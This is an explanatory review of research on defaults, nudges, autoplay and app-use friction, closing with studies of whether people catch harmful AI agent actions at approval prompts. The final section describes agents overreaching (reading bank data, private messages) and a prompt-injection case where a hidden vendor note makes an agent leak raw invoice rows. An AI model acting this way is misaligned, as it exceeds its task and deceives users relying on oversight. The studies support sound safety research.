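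Registered donors do not always become actual donors. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, found a statistically significantly higher rate of actual donations in opt-out countries. But *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that collect and transplant organs.

A default can also matter because people have no settled preference. Johnson and Goldstein reasoned that if people felt strongly about organ donation, defaults "should have little or no effect" (quoted in *In the Literature*, 2005). In their later article, they argue that people construct such decisions in response to the question. If so, the question of whether someone "really" wanted the default may have no answer. This can't be the whole explanation, however. Columbia Business School cites a study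 in which 85% of Americans supported organ donation but only 28% had signed a donor card, which suggests that some people have a preference but haven't acted on it.

### How large the effect is

Researchers use a measure called Cohen's d to combine studies with different outcomes. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a d of 0.68 would be a rise of about ten IQ points.

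*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) averaged the effect of defaults across 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, each comparing an opt-in group with an opt-out group. Where the outcome was a yes or no, the opt-out default raised the share of people with the preselected option by an average of 27 percentage points, enough to turn 40% into 67%.

The effect of defaults varied widely around the average. In 46 of the 58 comparisons, the default had a significant effect in the expected direction. In ten it had no significant effect, and in two it backfired. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better for purchases than for environmental choices, perhaps because people care less about which product they get, but Jachimowicz and colleagues call that explanation speculation.

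A larger dispute concerns nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open and don't significantly change the financial incentives. Nudges include defaults, reminders and labels. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 400 effects and reported a corrected average effect size (d) of 0.43. It also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

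Other researchers then argued that most of this average came from publication bias. Studies that find an effect are more likely to reach a journal than studies that find nothing, so an average of published results can be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in the same data, and the average fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between -0.01 and 0.08.

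A later second-order meta-analysis pooled 14 meta-analyses, covering about 30 million participants. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotion Beyond Bias* that its average effect was 0.27. One correction for bias left this almost unchanged, but another, which allows for small studies tending to report larger effects, reduced it to practically zero.

| Analysis | What it averages | Published d | d after correction |
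|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Mertens and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.31 if bias is moderate, 0.08 if severe |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges, same data | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges that change how options are structured, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Second-order analysis, in Conti and colleagues | 14 meta-analyses of nudges | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004, depending on the method |

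The case against nudges as a whole is much stronger than the case against defaults. Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided for the group of nudges that includes defaults. After correction, the plausible range for that group's effect ran from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the data favored a real effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues see no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges in general, but they name defaults as an exception. In an early version of Mertens and colleagues' data, defaults alone had an average effect of 0.62.

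The evidence for that exception is weaker than it seems. Szaszi and colleagues cite only Jachimowicz and colleagues for it, and the bias tests in that meta-analysis aren't conclusive. One test suggested that studies with *larger* effects were missing, which is why the corrected figure in the table is higher than the published one, but such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. The field's founders also helped write both papers. Eric Johnson is an author of the meta-analysis, and Daniel Goldstein of the critique that exempts defaults. The papers may still be right, but they aren't independent confirmation.

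The corrected averages may also be misleading. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn point out that the largest effect on food choices in the nudge data came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and people ate more of it. The researcher who ran that study said it involved no nudge. Averaging its result with that of a study of menu layout doesn't give a useful estimate of either effect. Simmons and his colleagues also suspect that many researchers don't test defaults because everyone already knows they work, which would make the published average too low.

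Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds a technical objection to the near-zero averages. The models behind them assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, but 91% of the published effects are positive. A curve centered near zero therefore implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Those studies may exist, but the data are also consistent with most nudges having a small effect and a few having a large one. A method that doesn't assume a bell curve gave an average of 0.37 for the positive effects alone, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. It leaves out the negative results, so it doesn't measure how often nudges fail.

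Field trials give reason for caution about nudges in general. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) cites a comparison between journal articles and 126 trials, including unsuccessful ones, by two large American "nudge units". The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the trials. No such correction could explain away the pension result, in which thousands of dollars were at stake and participation rose from about half to 86%. Defaults can clearly have large effects, but the average of 0.68 is much less certain and poorly predicts the effect of any particular default.

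### Why people stay

Five explanations come up repeatedly in this research, and they differ in what they imply about consent:

- Effort: switching takes work, and the person may judge that it isn't worth it.
- Implied advice: the person assumes that whoever set the default knows best.
- Reference point: the default feels like something the person already has, so giving it up feels like a loss.
- Inattention: the person doesn't know about the default or has forgotten it.
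- Delay: the person intends to switch and keeps putting it off.

Someone who keeps a default because it looks like advice has made a choice of a sort, but it's a good one only if the advice is honest. Someone who has grown attached to a default does want it, though partly because it was the default. Effort is harder to classify, because a person who can't be bothered to change a ringtone is probably content enough with it, but a person who gives up after four cancellation pages isn't. Someone who never notices the default hasn't made a decision, and someone who keeps putting off a change prefers something else.

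Jachimowicz and colleagues asked two trained coders to judge how much each study's default would have made opting out an effort, implied advice, or given people a new reference point. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more implied advice or a stronger reference point. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies had varied how hard it was to opt out. Institutions do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement. Remaining a donor after that change is much weaker evidence of consent than leaving the box unticked was.

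When people treat a default as implied advice, its influence depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A Claude Code user who took Anthropic's defaults as recommendations, for example, would have switched from Manual mode to auto mode when the default changed, without forming a view of either.

### How delay works

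Someone can want to leave a default every day and still stay on it because they keep putting off the switch. Suppose that switching to a better setting takes 5 units of effort today and brings 1 unit of benefit a day for the next 30 days. The net gain is 30 − 5 = 25, so the person should switch.

But suppose the person gives everything in the future half its real value. Economists call this present bias. The effort of switching today counts in full, while the benefits all lie in the future:

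- Switch today: −5 + (30 ÷ 2) = 10
- Switch tomorrow: (−5 + 29) ÷ 2 = 12

Waiting a day gives up one day of benefit, which feels like a loss of only 0.5, and the effort feels like 2.5 instead of 5 because it is now in the future. The person therefore plans to switch tomorrow. The next day, the effort is immediate again, so the person postpones again. This continues until too few days remain for switching to be worthwhile. The person loses all 25 units without ever having decided to keep the default.

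The trap works only if the person believes they will switch tomorrow. Someone who knows they will postpone again compares switching today with switching much later or never, and so acts sooner. A real deadline has the same effect. If today were the only chance, the choice would be between 10 and nothing, and the person would switch.

Making the switch easier also helps, but in this example the effort must fall below 1 before waiting stops looking better. If it fell only from 5 to 3, switching today would be worth 12 and switching tomorrow 13, so the person would still wait. A company that nearly halved the work of changing a setting would then see no change in how many people kept the default, and might wrongly conclude that they liked it.

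### Experiments that separate the causes

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) tested several explanations at once in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* A large private employer in Afghanistan was introducing a savings account linked to employees' salaries. The researchers randomly assigned some employees to contribute by default and others to contribute nothing unless they signed up. Automatic enrollment raised participation by 40 percentage points. To get the same increase with money, the employer would have had to add 50% to employees' contributions.

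The researchers then made further changes, each designed to weaken one possible cause. They concluded that the default worked mainly through present bias, as in the example above, and through the mental effort of comparing savings plans. Both are reasons not to treat keeping a default as consent. But employees who had saved by default were also more likely to choose to save once the experiment ended, and to think saving was important, so the default had apparently led some of them to want it. A company could fairly cite a result like this to show that people are satisfied now, but not to show that they would have agreed at the start.

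People may also keep a default because they are short of time. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an experiment in which 122 people could give a ten-cent bonus they had just earned to a children's cancer charity. Half would donate unless they clicked a smiley face, and the other half only if they clicked it. White and colleagues recorded how long each person took. In later experiments they set the time, sometimes allowing only two seconds.

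Defaults had more effect on people who had little time to decide, and almost none on people who had longer. This was true even when participants didn't know their time was limited, so the effect doesn't depend on feeling rushed. Two earlier studies found that time made no difference, but White and colleagues point out that even the quick decisions in those studies took around twenty seconds or more. Netflix's five-second countdown is much closer to the conditions in which defaults were strong. The comparison is loose, since viewers can still stop the next episode after it starts, and few people care much about the ten cents at stake in the experiments.

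A lack of time can't explain the pension result either. New employees had months to change their contributions, and White and colleagues themselves list this choice among the slow decisions in which a default still had an effect. A short countdown gives people no chance to object, but a permanent setting lets them put off objecting indefinitely.

Inattention is easiest to see in subscriptions, because replacing a payment card sometimes interrupts them. Automatic billing can fail until the subscriber enters the new card details, so the subscriber has to decide whether to continue. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied card records for ten popular services and found that cancellations rose sharply in the months when cards were replaced. The services hadn't changed for those customers, so many of them had evidently been paying for something they wouldn't have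 actively renewed.

Einav and colleagues used a model of these decisions to estimate that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. At the low end, most subscribers seem to have wanted what they were paying for, and at the high end most of the revenue came from inattentive subscribers. A failed payment makes cancellation the default, so some of the people who cancelled probably liked the service but were slow to type in a new card number. Their cancellations are also evidence that what people do by default is a poor guide to what they want.

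Some evidence suggests that people sometimes keep a default because they want it, not just out of inertia. Conti and colleagues cite research in which nudges worked better when people already wanted the option, whether or not the researchers told them about the nudge. This fits the donor experiment, where nearly everyone kept a default that matched most people's wishes. A default can therefore help people do what they intended, which is the usual argument for automatic pension enrollment.

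### When people leave a default

Inertia alone doesn't seem to explain why people keep defaults, because it should make defaults work almost everywhere, and they don't. White and colleagues describe a study of whether parents would have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. Of the parents who had to opt in, 75% agreed, compared with 52% when vaccination was the default. Parents take such decisions seriously, and some may have resented having their consent presumed.

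A company can also talk people out of a default. Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit card purchases. By default, the bank declines the payment and charges nothing. Willis (2013) explains in *When Nudges Fail* why this protected fewer people than regulators had hoped. Banks wanted customers to opt in, so they made opting in easy and marketed it heavily, often to people who were anxious or confused about what would happen if a payment failed. Many of the customers who overdrew most often, and so had the most to lose, gave up the protection.

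Willis's example shows that leaving a default is no better evidence of preference than keeping one. How long a default lasts depends on whether whoever controls the design wants people to keep it. Video platforms profit when people leave autoplay on. If a law turned it off by default, the companies would have a reason to keep asking viewers to turn it back on, and a high opt-in rate could reflect those repeated requests as much as viewers' enthusiasm for autoplay.

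A default's effects can also shrink over time even if people never reverse it. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues followed employees in nine 401(k) plans and found that automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income. Automatic annual increases in contributions added another 0.3%. Many employees opted out of those increases, and many changed jobs, at which point much of the money left the accounts. High first-year participation therefore led to much less extra saving than earlier work implied.

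This weakens the case for automatic enrollment as a policy, but what people wanted remains unclear. Someone who empties a pension account after losing a job may have been saving against their will, or may have wanted to save but needed the money for rent. So researchers should track a default's effects for years before deciding how large they are.

### Requiring people to choose

The simplest way to learn whether people want a default is to remove it and make them choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a company that required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. Enrollment was 28 percentage points higher than under an opt-in system. Employees who were required to choose were saving about as much after three months at the company as opt-in employees were after thirty months.

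Since the form didn't preselect an answer, the extra enrollment can't have come from people who accepted a default. Most of those employees evidently wanted to save but would have taken more than two years to enroll under the old system. The deadline got them to act sooner, as it does in the example of delay.

Requiring a choice takes up the time of people who would have been happy with a sensible default, and some of them may not know enough to choose well. Carroll and colleagues favor requiring a choice when people want different things and tend to procrastinate. A default makes more sense when one option suits nearly everyone, or when the decision needs expertise that most people lack.

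By that reasoning, autoplay is a good candidate for a required choice. Viewers differ in whether they want the next episode to start by itself, and they need no expertise to state their preference. A streaming service could ask once, after a viewer's first few episodes, with neither answer preselected. It could instead ask only a random sample of viewers and compare their answers with the settings everyone else keeps. The sample would serve the same purpose as the third group did for organ donation.

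A coding agent's permission mode is a harder case. Developers also want different things, but a new user who has to pick a mode before the agent has run any commands has little basis for choosing and may take whichever option the company lists first. That choice may also stop suiting them, since people supervise agents differently once they have used them for a while.

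## What happens when autoplay and endless feeds are switched off or interrupted

In the summer of 2023, scientists at the University of Chicago had 38 American regular Netflix users turn off autoplay for 10 to 17 days while another 38 kept it on (*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*). A browser extension checked that nobody changed the setting. Afterwards, the participants requested their viewing records from Netflix so the researchers could compare the study period with the six months before it.

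With Netflix's autoplay off, sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter than the usual 56 minutes or so. The researchers found no clear change in the time between sessions, so there is no sign that people made up the lost viewing later. The gap between episodes grew by 24 seconds. UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* presents this as time to reflect, though viewers probably needed some of it to find the remote.

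Both groups watched more each day during the study than before it, but the increase was 21 minutes smaller in the group without autoplay. The group that kept autoplay must therefore have added more than 21 minutes to a usual total of about 50. The researchers suggest that taking part in a study about Netflix made people think about it more. Session length is a more reliable measure because it hardly changed in the group that kept autoplay.

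Netflix's records show only what played, so some of the 17.6 minutes may have gone unwatched. Several participants used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep, and autoplay can start another episode after a viewer has fallen asleep.

### What each kind of interruption leaves to the person

Besides restoring a stopping point, as turning autoplay off does, researchers have tried removing a feature altogether and adding a reminder to it.

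| Intervention | If the person does nothing | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | There is no feed to scroll | Use the rest of the service |
| Restore a stopping point | The activity stops or never starts | Go on, by taking a deliberate step |
| Add a reminder | The activity continues | Stop, or dismiss the reminder |

A reminder leaves the default as it was. Someone who ignores it keeps scrolling, just as before.

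Removal is the least studied approach. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a 2026 review of 32 studies, found only four that blocked or removed something, compared with five that added friction (a small obstacle) and ten that had people monitor their own use.

The existing results are encouraging. *Imagining, Studying and Realising A Less Harmful App Ecosystem* (2022) reports that when Lyngs and colleagues removed the news feed from Facebook on desktop computers, people spent less time on the site and felt more in control. But removing the whole feed also removes posts people want to see, and the result can't show how much of the change came from the feed being endless.

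A trial on Twitter organized posts into lists and told people when they had run out of new ones. They felt more in control than with the usual endless feed, according to *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024). In that paper's own experiment, 30 participants had to react to each post before they could see more. They remembered the posts better, but most of them found the design frustrating.

### A pause before opening an app

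The phone app one sec interrupts people as they open an app such as Instagram. It shows a message, makes them wait briefly and lets them back out. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people for six weeks and found that they backed out in 36% of attempts. One sec's website reports a total fall in use of 57%, which implies that people also tried to open the apps less often or left them sooner.

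Riedel founded one sec and Grüning is its lead scientist, so both have an interest in the result. Also, people who install such an app tend to want to cut down already.

A randomized trial by Denmark's competition authority is more informative, although it used the same app and the same two researchers collaborated on it. For Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 used their iPhones normally for two weeks. For the next four weeks, each had one of three versions of one sec:

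- **Waiting:** each time they opened social media, they waited six seconds and then chose whether to go on. Their use fell by 36%.
- **Planning:** they first set a time limit for the session, and had to do a small task to extend it. Their use fell by 31%.
- **Reflection:** every fifth time, they answered questions about why they were opening the app and how they felt. Their use barely changed.

The reductions appeared at once and lasted all four weeks. The trial had no untreated group, but the reflection group is a fair substitute, since a busier school term would have affected all three groups. More seriously, the logs covered only the apps participants had connected to one sec on their phones, so a teenager who switched to a tablet would appear to have cut down.

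Teenagers in the waiting group opened social media 59% less often, but each session was 40% longer on average. This makes sense because anyone who leaves for more than a minute has to wait again, which discourages leaving. The feed also still had no end. A pause before opening therefore works best against habitual checking and does little for someone who is already scrolling.

### Limits that people set for themselves

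Another approach is to let people decide in advance when to stop. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, summarize an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Some participants could set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on the version they had, they could extend the limit at once, after a delay of two to 20 minutes, or not at all.

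Of the people given a tool for setting optional limits, 89% set one. Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool used social media 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the control group, and the effect didn't fade. People in the group were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

The delay before a new limit takes effect counters present bias, because someone choosing tomorrow's limit isn't in the middle of a video. Delaying an extension helps similarly, since the person has to decide about a few minutes from now, when the temptation may have passed. Apple's and Google's built-in tools lose this advantage because they let people override a limit immediately.

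Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. During the three paid weeks, these participants used social media 56 minutes less a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using it 12 minutes less a day because part of the change had become a habit.

The researchers estimate from both experiments that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The estimate was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A strict limit for everyone would therefore restrict many people who have little to gain from it.

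These estimates come from people recruited through Facebook advertisements before short videos came to dominate many feeds. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and they expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Because the limits covered whole apps, the 31% does not measure the effect of infinite scroll or autoplay.

### Reminders during scrolling

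*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested interruptions in the middle of a feed. Over seven days, 104 Android users scrolled as usual through TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes without a break, the phone did one of three things at random: it showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually covered the screen with black spots, or vibrated more and more strongly.

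Half of the time, people stopped within seven seconds of the pop-up, 28 seconds of the vibration, and 56 seconds of the spots. People who scored high on impulsiveness rated the pop-up most effective, perhaps because it was the only one that plainly told them to stop.

Those seven seconds probably overstate the pop-up's effect. The researchers paid participants for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only once they had stopped scrolling, so the pop-up also signalled that a small payment was available. The study also had no uninterrupted sessions for comparison, so some people might have stopped after 15 minutes anyway.

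In 13.7% of the cases where people stopped, they were scrolling again within five minutes. The true share is probably higher, because the software recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes and so missed shorter return visits.

Reminders seem to have less effect outside experiments. The Danish authority notes that TikTok's own daily reminders appear to have had a minimal effect on teenagers. TechCentral.ie's *European Commission finds TikTok contravened Digital Services Act* reports the Commission's preliminary view that users can simply click the reminders away. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, an experiment with gentle features built into iPhones, people began returning to their old habits after a few days.

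Reminders can work better when people choose the threshold. Wellspent, another phone app, fills the screen with a message when someone reaches a limit they set for an app they find problematic. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomized trial in which Wellspent reduced the time people spent on their most problematic social media apps but didn't significantly improve their confidence that they could manage their use.

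How people feel about a reminder doesn't predict whether they will follow it. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt and Rixen, 2025), an earlier seven-day study of 72 people, found that sleepy people resented interruptions less. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that they were also less likely to act on them. A platform could therefore design a reminder that users don't mind because it doesn't get them to stop scrolling.

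Stopping points that people choose for themselves last better, though people still take breaks from them. In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues studied people who used one sec in everyday life. They found that these users tried to open the targeted apps less often over time. Users sometimes switched the pauses off and overused the apps, but they recovered quickly after switching the pauses back on. People may keep such a tool partly because they can leave it and return.

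### Whether people wanted the minutes they lost

Use may fall because the default had been keeping people there longer than they wanted, or because the extra effort put them off something they did want. If the effort is the reason, a six-second wait before opening an e-book would reduce reading too.

The Danish trial has some evidence for each. Teenagers in the waiting group could back out only after the six seconds were over, and they did so 27.6% of the time. They had already waited, so the wait can't be why they left. Given a moment to think, they evidently didn't want to go on. But backing out can't account for the whole 59% fall in sessions. They must also have tried to open the apps less often, and the prospect of waiting could well have deterred them.

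The results for individual apps also suggest that friction isn't very selective. Waiting cut TikTok use by 42% and Snapchat use by 40%, although Snapchat is largely for messages between friends. The difference would probably have been bigger if the pause had removed only mindless viewing. Some participants complained that they couldn't reply to people quickly.

If people valued the use they lost, they should be less happy without it. In the Danish trial, social connection, fear of missing out and satisfaction with social media didn't change significantly in any group. In the waiting group, 56% called taking part a positive experience and 10% called it a negative one. So the lost use can't have mattered greatly to most of them, though the survey could have missed small losses because it had only 208 follow-up answers split among three groups.

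The effects on people's sense of control are less consistent. It rose when people lost the Facebook feed or got finite lists on Twitter, but the Danish teenagers felt no more in control after cutting their use by a third. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 120 American YouTube users, found that autoplay and recommendations mostly undermined people's sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. On Netflix, by contrast, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they watched before the experiment began. Half of them then turned autoplay off and had much shorter sessions, which suggests that people can feel in control even while autoplay influences how long they watch.

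Regret would be the most direct measure, but these trials mostly measure it indirectly. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, participants given limits or payments less often reported using their phones mindlessly or for longer than intended. This is consistent with their having cut time they didn't want to spend. The gain in overall well-being was small, at 0.09 standard deviations for the payments, and not statistically significant for the limits.

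Willingness to keep the change is stronger evidence that people prefer it, since those who had lost something they wanted would try to get it back. The participants who paid to keep their time limits wanted a restriction on their own use. Among the Netflix users who had tried going without autoplay, about half planned to turn it back on, a third planned to keep it off, and the rest were undecided.

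The third who planned to keep autoplay off matter because the researchers had excluded anyone who had turned it off before. These people had kept the default until the experiment made them try the alternative, which they then preferred. But the half who wanted autoplay back had also tried both settings, and some of them said they didn't want to reach for the remote. One liked "putting things back like they were", which is closer to inertia than to enthusiasm for autoplay.

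Participants' opinions of autoplay before the experiment were a poor guide to whether they would want to keep it off. All of them had autoplay on beforehand, though 62% expressed reluctance about having content play automatically. After living without it, only a third of the group that had turned it off planned to leave it off.

Allcott and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish the two readings. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it when they choose in advance. If people would also choose it in advance, it is merely engaging. Netflix could apply this test to autoplay by asking one random sample of viewers in the afternoon which setting they want that evening, and asking another as an episode ends. If far more people chose "off" in the afternoon, convenience would be a poor explanation for leaving autoplay on at night.

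## Do people catch a harmful action when they are asked?

A viewer deciding whether to watch another episode only needs to know what they want. Someone who gets an approval prompt from an AI agent also has to judge whether the action could do harm, often from one line of technical text and in the middle of other work. Asking before each action makes sense if people can do this, but the case for making an automated reviewer the default depends on their mostly failing.

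### Warnings on phones and in browsers

In 2012, Android listed everything an app could access on one screen before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched others install apps in a laboratory. In the laboratory, 17% of participants looked at the permissions during installation, and 42% didn't know that permissions existed, according to slides by co-author Egelman (2012). In the survey, 17.5% said they looked, so people weren't exaggerating how careful they were.

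One explanation is habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps happening without consequences. Someone who has accepted fifty permission screens without noticing any trouble has learned to expect no harm from ignoring them.

People do heed some warnings, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates, and 70% of Chrome's. Firefox stored the sites a user had already accepted and Chrome didn't, so Chrome's users probably saw more repeat warnings.

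We should expect people to treat an agent's approval prompt more like a certificate warning in Chrome than like a malware warning, which is rare, fills the page and names a danger. Approval prompts are common, look much the same each time and usually precede something harmless.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and 97.1% in Kiro, even though Kiro showed prompts before only 15.8% of tool calls in the week that Giri and Raina examined.

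These rates can't show whether people read the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and two users each refuse 30:

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless user | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

The careless user might refuse requests because they changed their mind or pressed the wrong key. The two users differ in their catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a person refuses. The share of harmless actions they refuse matters too, since someone who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate and a useless agent. A company can't calculate either share from its logs unless someone works out afterwards which requests were harmful. Researchers therefore plant harmful requests and count how often people refuse them.

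Users' 39% rejection rate for plans has the same limitation. It suggests that people engage with plans, but a user can reject one because it is clumsy or incomplete. We can't tell from the rate whether users would spot a dangerous step in a plan they otherwise liked.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

In the largest experiment of this kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

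The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having these testers check whatever auto mode allowed would have added almost nothing. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the total share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

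The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The difference is consistent with habituation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so showing fewer prompts would not have stopped most of them from approving it.

People probably catch more harmful commands at work than they did in this experiment. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a command that deleted files threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have approved it for that reason. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so we can't tell whether a few people notice such commands reliably or everyone notices them occasionally. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support a change of default that it wanted to make.

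On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the commands were more obviously dangerous than many real mistakes. Obvious danger is also easier for an automated reviewer to catch. Independent tests found that auto mode does much worse when the problem is a limit the user never stated, where a person has the advantage. Anthropic's experiment is therefore strong evidence that a prompt by itself often fails to stop a plainly dangerous command, but much weaker evidence about a developer looking after their own company's database.

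### Everyday actions in plain words

People did far better in an experiment that required no technical knowledge. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The description of each action used ordinary language and included the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

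Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approval of each action:** the participant decided on all 18.
- **Automated review:** a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant.
- **Rules in advance:** the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

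| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either, though the time spent writing them would matter less over weeks of use than in one short session.

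The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about (67%). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

Private information is the clearest case. Both actions in this category were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach when they wrote the rule, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice, but it would have stopped the actions only if they refused when asked.

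People with rules approved the same actions more often than people without them:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

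Part of this gap exists because the most cautious people could choose "never", which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. That can't explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% in the earlier table already counts everything that the "never" rules blocked. People may have relaxed because they felt their rules had dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, since Yan didn't ask participants why they approved actions.

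With automated review, the model referred ten doubtful actions to the participant, including all seven overreach actions, so any overreach that went ahead did so because a person approved it. Although seven in ten of this group's prompts concerned overreach, people still approved 46% of those. If the model had blocked all ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the user needed. Yan's experiment is therefore closer to a test of Kiro and GitHub Copilot, which refer doubtful actions to the user, than of a reviewer that decides alone, as auto mode usually does.

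Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Many users would be glad if an assistant called the airport, and Yan counts the call as overreach only because the task didn't include it. Excluding that call, people who approved each action let through about a third of the overreach. The participants had no real money or messages at risk, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than everyone else, but among people recruited together, the gap between the rules group and those who approved each action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

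Participants felt in control under all three designs, even the one that blocked least. The Netflix viewers also felt in control while autoplay lengthened their sessions. A company that asks users whether they feel in control will learn little about whether its prompts protect them.

Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish why, but how the actions were described is probably part of the reason. Anyone can understand what is at stake in "Read private messages", but understanding a shell command takes time and the ability to read it.

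### What a prompt would have to show

Even a plain description covers only the next action, and the harm may depend on what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note get the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that it breaks the restriction.

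Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
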